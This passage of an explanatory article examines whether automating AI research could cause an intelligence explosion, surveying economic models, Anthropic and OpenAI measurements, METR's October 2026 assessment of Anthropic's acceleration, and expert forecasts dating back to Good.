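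In his model, an explosion needs efficiency and capability each to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one does not make up for too little in the other. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI cannot do. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, so the number of AI researchers doesn't grow. But research never has to become fully automated, as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly. This qualifies the emphasis that Aghion and his co-authors put on full automation.

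Tadepalli measures capability by *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the horizon for a 50% success rate had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He counts only the 46% of horizon growth that an earlier study attributed to better software rather than more computing.

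On his central estimates, the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to be above 1. He ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs, a figure he warns is not a probability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of runs, and knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

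The capability figure is less certain than it looks, because it extends a pattern from 96 tasks to research projects much longer than any of them and assumes that a task's difficulty for AI depends only on its length. Some work, such as judging which research direction is worth a year of a company's computing, may be hard for AI for other reasons. Similarly, Ord points out that an AI system's time horizon could rise to infinity simply because the system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. The model also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so it cannot be used to answer the objection that this computing would be a bottleneck. It also counts AI that becomes better than the best people at a task only as more efficient, so it does not cover an explosion driven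 by superhuman research judgement.

Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI could target efficiency. At his central estimate, lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model. But the estimate ranges from 0.45 to 2.52, which is too uncertain for any government to target a policy that precisely.

### Several loops at once

Holding the number of chips fixed simplifies the mathematics, but AI could also help design better chips and earn the money to buy more. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are judgements, not measurements. The loops with better odds are also slower, since a new chip factory takes years to build, while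 software can be changed within hours.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine such loops in one model. Research in one industry makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other industries. They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

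The six years start only after AI has taken over all software research, which is one of the main things in dispute, so they are not a forecast. The finding that a little automation outside the AI industry can help cause an explosion is more useful. It suggests that the rest of a country's research could contribute, at least until machines do most of that research as well.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies similar mathematics to competing laboratories, using a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. Suppose an improvement in AI could make later research 3% more productive, but half of that gain is lost in testing and deployment, and the improvement also makes further progress 1% harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5% ÷ 1%, or 1.5. Because this is above 1, the gain grows from one generation to the next, whereas it would die away if the number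 were below 1.

Laboratories also learn from one another. If two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, which is above the 1 needed to sustain the acceleration. This fits Hanson's picture of an economy that advances by sharing inventions better than Yudkowsky's picture of one project pulling far ahead of the rest of the world. A country that cut its laboratories off from everyone else's to protect a lead might therefore weaken the acceleration of its own research.

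In Burtsev's model, fast progress is also poor evidence of an explosion, because a company can speed up by buying chips and hiring people while its reproduction number stays below 1. Another company could already be above 1 and see little difference at first. Burtsev expects the acceleration to stop when a given approach to AI starts to run out of improvements, unless a major new idea extends it.

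### Working in parallel and waiting for results

Jones's equation allows for duplicated work but puts no limit on the speed of research, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in a day. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes of joining it, because they have to find, install and test improvements, and some of these steps must come before others.

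Trammell proposes that there is a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and that it rises as tools for dividing and combining work improve. Anthropic's tools for coordinating teams of AI agents are one of his examples. If this limit rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusions hold. If the tools improve more slowly, an explosion could still happen, but later. If they improve too slowly, automation leads only to faster exponential growth.

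In the simple model, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. With *r* = 1.2, growth accelerates only if the maximum number who can usefully work at once rises by at least 78% at the same time, so an increase only slightly short of doubling would be enough to prevent acceleration. With *r* = 3, a rise of 26% would be enough for growth to accelerate.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways, because they can start with the same knowledge and share results without years of training. But copies of one model share its biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects developers will eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than a human team. He also thinks automating research will probably still produce a technological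 explosion, but that the usual evidence is not enough to estimate when.

Delays also limit the speed. In Burtsev's model, an improvement has no effect on research until it is part of a working successor. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an extra gain doubles no faster than about every ten months, however many researchers or chips a company adds. Only a shorter cycle or a larger reproduction number would make it faster. A developer can shorten the cycle by using more efficient software to train an equally good model sooner, but that leaves less of the efficiency gain for making the model better.

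### A narrow explosion and the missing data

AI could also get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve AI software, from *broad* ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI can get a lot of practice at making programs faster because a computer can quickly check each attempt, but a computer cannot check a new theory of ageing that way. Narrow capabilities could speed up their own improvement and grow explosively while broad ones progressed at an ordinary pace.

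The explosion might also happen in only part of AI research. If some code uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts that are easy to test, and progress then stalls until AI can help with the rest.

Their condition for an acceleration that sustains itself multiplies three quantities:

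- how much software efficiency rises with research effort, which is *r*
- how much effective research effort rises when AI models become more capable
- how much more capable the models become when software efficiency rises

The product has to be above 1, and Cunningham and colleagues judge that it is currently below 1 but rising. A high *r* is therefore not enough if more capable models add little to research.

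A few companies hold most of the data needed to check this. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much computing the companies use to run AI systems that do research, the input that would grow fastest if AI took over research. They also found no record of total research spending over time. Estimates of software progress since 2024 are uncertain because companies no longer say how much computing they use to train their models. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how well AI research can run in parallel.

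Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more cheaply, for the same length of time and recording when extra agents stop helping. This would be fairly easy, and it would separate the effects of duplicated work from those of ideas getting harder to find. But the largest models take far longer to train than small ones, so agents that work well together on a small model might still spend most of their time waiting for training runs to finish on a large one.

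## Measurements of AI doing AI research

During 2026, AI companies published some of the data that economists had lacked, and outside researchers ran their own tests. Most of the figures show what a model can do on a set task, or how much work a company gives to its models. For a feedback loop to exist, that work must also make the next model better or bring it sooner.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system is estimated to succeed 50% of the time, where length is the time skilled people take. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the system's success rate on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) lists horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that.

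Anthropic concludes that the horizon now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months in the past. In its three examples, however, growth slowed from about 22-fold in the first year to eightfold in the second, although three models are too few to show much about the trend.

In spring 2026, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the system often fails. Once a system completes almost every task, the estimate depends on a handful of results on the longest ones. Adding longer tasks is expensive because someone has to spend weeks on a task before METR can say that it takes weeks.

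A 50% success rate is also a low standard for research, which requires many successive steps. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at three hours. With an 80% chance of success at each step, a system would complete ten steps of that length in a row without help only about 11% of the time.

### Anthropic's figures on its own work

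Anthropic reports that more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026 came from Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

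The eightfold rise in merged code may overstate the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, published his own estimate of what the rise implies, though others at METR disagree with it. One commenter pointed out that if engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each line still needed as much other work as before, they could merge only twice as much even if coding took no time. On that assumption, an eightfold rise means that people now do much less other work per line, or that Claude does some of that work too. Teams may also be trying out many more ideas in code without finding good ones any more often.

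Anthropic also polled 130 employees in its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. People also judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed down experienced programmers who believed the tools had made them faster.

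Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a task that doesn't rely on self-reports. It gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

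This is good evidence that AI has overtaken people at one part of the job, where the goal is fixed and a computer can score every attempt. It does not mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. As the company notes, the figure depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and code that expert engineers have already tuned leaves much less room. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems working alone may quickly use up the easy improvements, as people have often observed informally.

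Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

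The researcher had chosen poorly in all of these cases, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, though Claude was still the judge.

The most complete research project Anthropic describes was about whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

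In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks in the company's graph but completed none of them autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures the share of tasks rather than progress, so if the pace depends on a few decisions that people still make, it could rise a long way before research got much faster.

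### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's agents needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

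Naam reports that, in the company's data, its models succeeded without help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and about the same in July alone. OpenAI's claim is compatible with these numbers because its definition of "intern" allows for human direction, but such a system still needs a supervisor.

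Naam compares the 15 minutes with a horizon of four hours for the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times as long. Nobody measured the four-hour horizon; he derived it from the model's general benchmark score, using a rule of thumb from Epoch AI. Researchers also step in for reasons other than failure, such as saving time, and they probably hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would keep the success rate flat. But a 16-fold gap is too large for these effects to explain fully. Real research tasks are probably much messier than the ones in METR's set.

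OpenAI's figures give a more favourable impression. In July the company reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. It would be unlikely to increase that share so much if the models were useless, but the figure doesn't measure how much research they produce.

### Tests of research judgement

TasteVal, a test with eight tasks and 24 experts, measures how efficiently models experiment separately from how good their final results are. Experimental efficiency has doubled about every three months, but final performance only about every 14.6 months. At those rates, efficiency grows about 16-fold in a year and final performance less than twofold. The efficiency gain still matters because it reduces experiments' need for computing power, which is one of the main suspected bottlenecks. Neither rate can be very precise, because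 the test has only eight tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on something closer to ordinary science, the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A different company's model had a similar outcome on one of the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge another approach harshly. The study still fits the company data: the models can build and run an experiment, but often fail to produce research that an expert would accept.

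Anthropic argues that Claude could greatly speed up research without any research judgement of its own, if people spend only a few per cent of their time choosing directions. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Anthropic says Claude does well.

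If choosing research directions takes 5% of researchers' time and Claude does everything else instantly, the same people could direct 20 times as many projects. But they would also have to make 20 times as many good choices, which may not be possible for people who used to have a month to think between choices. Anthropic already faces a milder form of this problem, as people struggle to review the growing amount of code Claude writes.

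### Estimates of the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues used rough numbers to check whether this help is enough to meet their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that the product of three quantities must be above 1.

They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research input have both grown about threefold a year. The effect of software efficiency on capability comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when the computing used to train it grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better software has the same effect as more computing. For the product to reach 1, each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by

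1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or about 15%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI has since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff guessed, each point has raised productivity by about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The loop needs 15% per point to sustain itself, so on this estimate it does not yet do so.

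The weakest part is the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues say that they have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to better models, and they regard the fourfold gain as very probably too high. It is also a guess about how much faster people work, and people account for only part of the cost of research. On the other hand, the calculation spreads the gain evenly over 16 points, although the recent models have probably contributed most of it. Here is what their formula gives if one assumption changes at a time:

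| Assumption | Loop strength (above 1, it sustains itself) |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.56 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to staff, who are a third of research costs | 0.19 |
| The whole gain came with the latest 8 points | 1.1 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.2 |
| Software efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.21 |

Published estimates of software progress include both rates in the last two rows, so the data are compatible with either a loop that is already above the threshold of 1 or one that is five times too weak. It is more certain that the loop is getting stronger than that it is below 1, because each recent generation of models has plainly helped researchers more than the early ones did.

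Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2. The formula of Cunningham and colleagues gives the same range if AI has raised total research effort by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6 since early 2025. That is quite plausible, since a fourfold gain for staff who make up a third of costs would raise total effort by a factor of about 1.6.

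Naam's conclusion is most vulnerable if the strength of the loop changes quickly. A factor of five may not be a wide margin, since models went from giving no clear benefit to writing most of Anthropic's code in little more than a year. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough, because each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

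*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a later post on the same blog, gives other arguments on each side. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more research money than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies in effect that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which models suddenly became very good, because it has many modest discoveries that anyone persistent enough can find. Patel's comparison is strongest for improvements that a computer can check within minutes, and weaker for ideas that developers can test only by training a very large model.

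*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which 22 researchers published on 28 September, takes the possibility much more seriously than Naam does. It mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Extending METR's trend gives a similar date, since a horizon of 12 hours in early 2026 that doubles every four months would reach 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, in spring 2028. By contrast, the 80% horizon in OpenAI's own research hardly changed in the first seven months of 2026. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether success on METR's tasks carries over to real research.

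### Whether Anthropic's pace has doubled

One can also measure AI's effect on AI research by checking whether a company's models are improving faster, rather than by adding up the help that AI gives. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". To judge whether it has reached this threshold, the company compares its progress with a doubling of the earlier pace.

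In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

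Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The system card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7 times.

Early in November, the journalist Leighton Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 to 2025. If so, he added, it had largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But in an amended filing for its planned stock-market listing, quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. The company uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean something different,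 an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people, and says that it has not reached that point.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study so far, appeared a few days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

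METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

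That interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of method. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration would come from a starting point set too low.

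The result also depends on three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A sustained acceleration fits better when these models are included. Without them, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. A single jump would suggest that Anthropic had found one good idea, whereas a feedback loop should keep the pace high or raise it further.

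METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is below a threshold of two, but the gap is much smaller than the measurement error. Based on her reading of the report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration. Training computing kept growing and contributed to the progress, but according to METR its growth did not speed up. This does not rule out a contribution from the chips Anthropic uses for experiments or running AI agents. Some sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, criticised the study for a lack of rigour or argued that spending on computing was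 growing even faster than the models' abilities.

Anthropic as a whole has sped up far less than its employees say they have. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. People using AI as an assistant still produce most of Anthropic's research progress, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

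Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. The argument about helping competitors is reasonable, but the public must largely trust METR for the number.

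Even if the pace has doubled, the loop may be too weak to sustain itself. If, for illustration, AI tripled research effort during a year in which Anthropic's models gained 30 points on the index, the loop's strength in the formula of Cunningham and colleagues would be only about 0.24. Progress would be much faster, but it would still slow if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing. The benchmark scores could also exaggerate the real improvement, because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and the pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, METR acknowledges that its estimate could prove too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

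METR found no evidence that a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times during the eleven weeks. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these bottlenecks.

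## Predicted dates and expert opinion since 1965

METR's estimate for Anthropic covers one company over about a year. Forecasts of when machines will overtake people date back to at least the 1960s, when Good made two.

For decades the best-known dates came from individuals like Good, but researchers later began to poll groups of experts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported polls from 2012 and 2013. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It ran the latest in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

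The table also includes three other kinds of forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute questions AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record, and published its latest dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, and the table uses its figures from July 2026. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Field, Douglas and Krueger discussed with the researchers they interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

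| Made in | By | Event | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Good | A machine designs its own successor | 1978 | Failed |
| 1965 | Good | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000, more likely than not | Failed |
| 1988 | Moravec | Supercomputer as powerful as a brain | 2010 | Met, on his own estimate of the brain |
| 1993 | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
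| Late 1990s | Moravec | Human-level AI | 2040 | Open |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | AI that can do everything a person can | 2029 | Open |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| 2012–13 | Polls reported by Müller and Bostrom | AI does most jobs as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040–2050, 90% by 2075 | Open |
| 2016 | AI Impacts survey | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2061 | Open |
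| 2024 | AI Impacts survey | The same | 50% by 2042 | Open |
| 2025 | AI Futures Project | AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence | During 2027 (a scenario) | Open |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 | Open |
| 2026 | Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Open |
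| 2026 | Metaculus | First "general AI system" | October 2032 | Open |

Only three of these forecasts have a clear result. The successful one was Moravec's hardware forecast, which extended a steady trend. IBM's Roadrunner passed a thousand trillion calculations per second in 2008, ten times his higher figure for the brain. Vinge's range runs until 2030, but he also wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023.

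### Why the dates are hard to compare

The table combines predictions of human-level AI, automated AI research and superintelligence, which could arrive many years apart. Kurzweil puts the singularity sixteen years after human-level AI, while *AI 2027* puts superintelligence one year after human-level AI. AI might also take over AI research long before any robot can wire a house. In that case, an intelligence explosion could begin well before AI reached human level on a strict definition.

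"Human-level" has meant different things in different surveys. In the polls of 2012 and 2013, it meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts asks about machines that do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is much harder to meet, so it should produce later dates. But the latest AI Impacts date, 2042, is near the early end of the range from the older polls. Expert opinion has therefore probably shifted further toward earlier dates than the figures suggest, although the surveys also polled different groups of experts.

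The wording of a question can matter even more than the definition. AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task, and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance:

| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
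| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so the predicted dates for tasks and occupations should be close. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they do not know why the dates differ so much. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows questions about specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have predicted when employers would use the machines, although both questions concern only feasibility.

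Forecasts also depend on the form of the answer. In the 2023 survey, people who named the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years ahead, in roughly 2040. People who instead gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years ahead, in roughly 2057. The published date of 2047 falls between the two because it gives both groups equal weight.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that experts surveyed in 2016 expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. The same survey predicted machines that could do every task in only 45 years. These forecasts contradict each other, because a machine that could do every task could also do AI research. The later date, for AI researchers, matters more for an intelligence explosion.

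The predicted dates also depend on conditions and definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 applies only if AI meets the institute's definition before 2100. The experts gave that a median chance of 80%, so their overall forecast reaches even odds somewhat later than 2050. On Metaculus, the forecast dates for two definitions of general AI are about four years apart, and the definition with the later date includes a test of robotics.

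### Do failed predictions count against new ones?

Sceptics often point out that people have wrongly predicted thinking machines for sixty years. This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a precise date, but it is weaker evidence about whether superintelligence is near. Forecasts that are too early fail even when the event eventually happens, so Good's dates would have passed without superintelligence whether it was now near or distant.

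One can put a rough number on how much the wait itself should count. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that an event has some fixed but unknown chance of happening each year. If it has not happened in *n* years, the chance that it happens in the next *m* is

*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1).

Good published his argument 61 years ago, and the singularity has not yet arrived. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that it arrives in the next 25 years is 25 ÷ 87, or about 29%. This is a poor forecast because the rule ignores everything people know about AI, but it shows that sixty years of waiting are compatible with a substantial chance of arrival by mid-century.

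In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. That is a drop of 27 years over an eight-year period, which contradicts another common complaint, that human-level AI always stays the same number of years away.

The newer dates are not necessarily more accurate. The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after ChatGPT appeared, when the predicted date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific milestones, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these milestones were already predicted to be less than ten years away, so their dates had little room to move earlier. Still, respondents seem to have changed their general expectations more than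 their views on particular abilities.

Specific milestones are a better test of forecasters because many have already been met or missed. In 2016, researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python around 2024, but OpenAI's Codex could do so in 2021. They expected it to match the best students in the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics contest, around 2050. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the top student scored 90. But the researchers in 2016 also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and respondents in 2023 thought this had still not happened.

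Three examples out of 32 cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that researchers underestimated progress on work done on a computer and overestimated it on physical work. The 2023 respondents may have underestimated progress on computer work again. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), the text of an October lecture by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, includes among the year's examples a proposed AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on that list. If mathematicians accept the solution, the forecast was 24 years too late.

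The Forecasting Research Institute likewise says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Sceptics have made similar mistakes. Modis, for instance, expected the number of transistors on a chip to increase at most another eightfold, but it has increased far more.

However, it would be a mistake to move every other predicted date earlier by the same amount. An AI system that passes an exam 25 years earlier than predicted may still need people to choose its research problems, and the experts who rejected the AI agents' NeurIPS projects were judging something much closer to a researcher's job. A good record on benchmarks is better evidence about the next benchmark than about when a machine will replace a whole laboratory, because no one has yet scored a forecast of that kind.

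People in the field also keep changing their dates. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, long said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, was five to ten years away. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that early in 2026 he shortened this to three to five years, and by October to two or three. Clark now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). His reasons include apparently creative results in mathematics and rapid gains in experimental efficiency on TasteVal, which does not test the choice of problem.

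### What researchers think of the explosion argument

The 2016 survey also asked about the intelligence explosion. It described an argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents rated the chance that this was broadly correct:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
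|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Of the respondents, 29% found it likely or quite likely, 50% found it unlikely or quite unlikely, and the remaining 21% gave it roughly even odds. Few dismissed the idea outright, but few expected an especially sudden change. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them.

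Researchers' answers about what would follow human-level AI hardly changed in 2022 or 2023, although they expected it to arrive much sooner than before.

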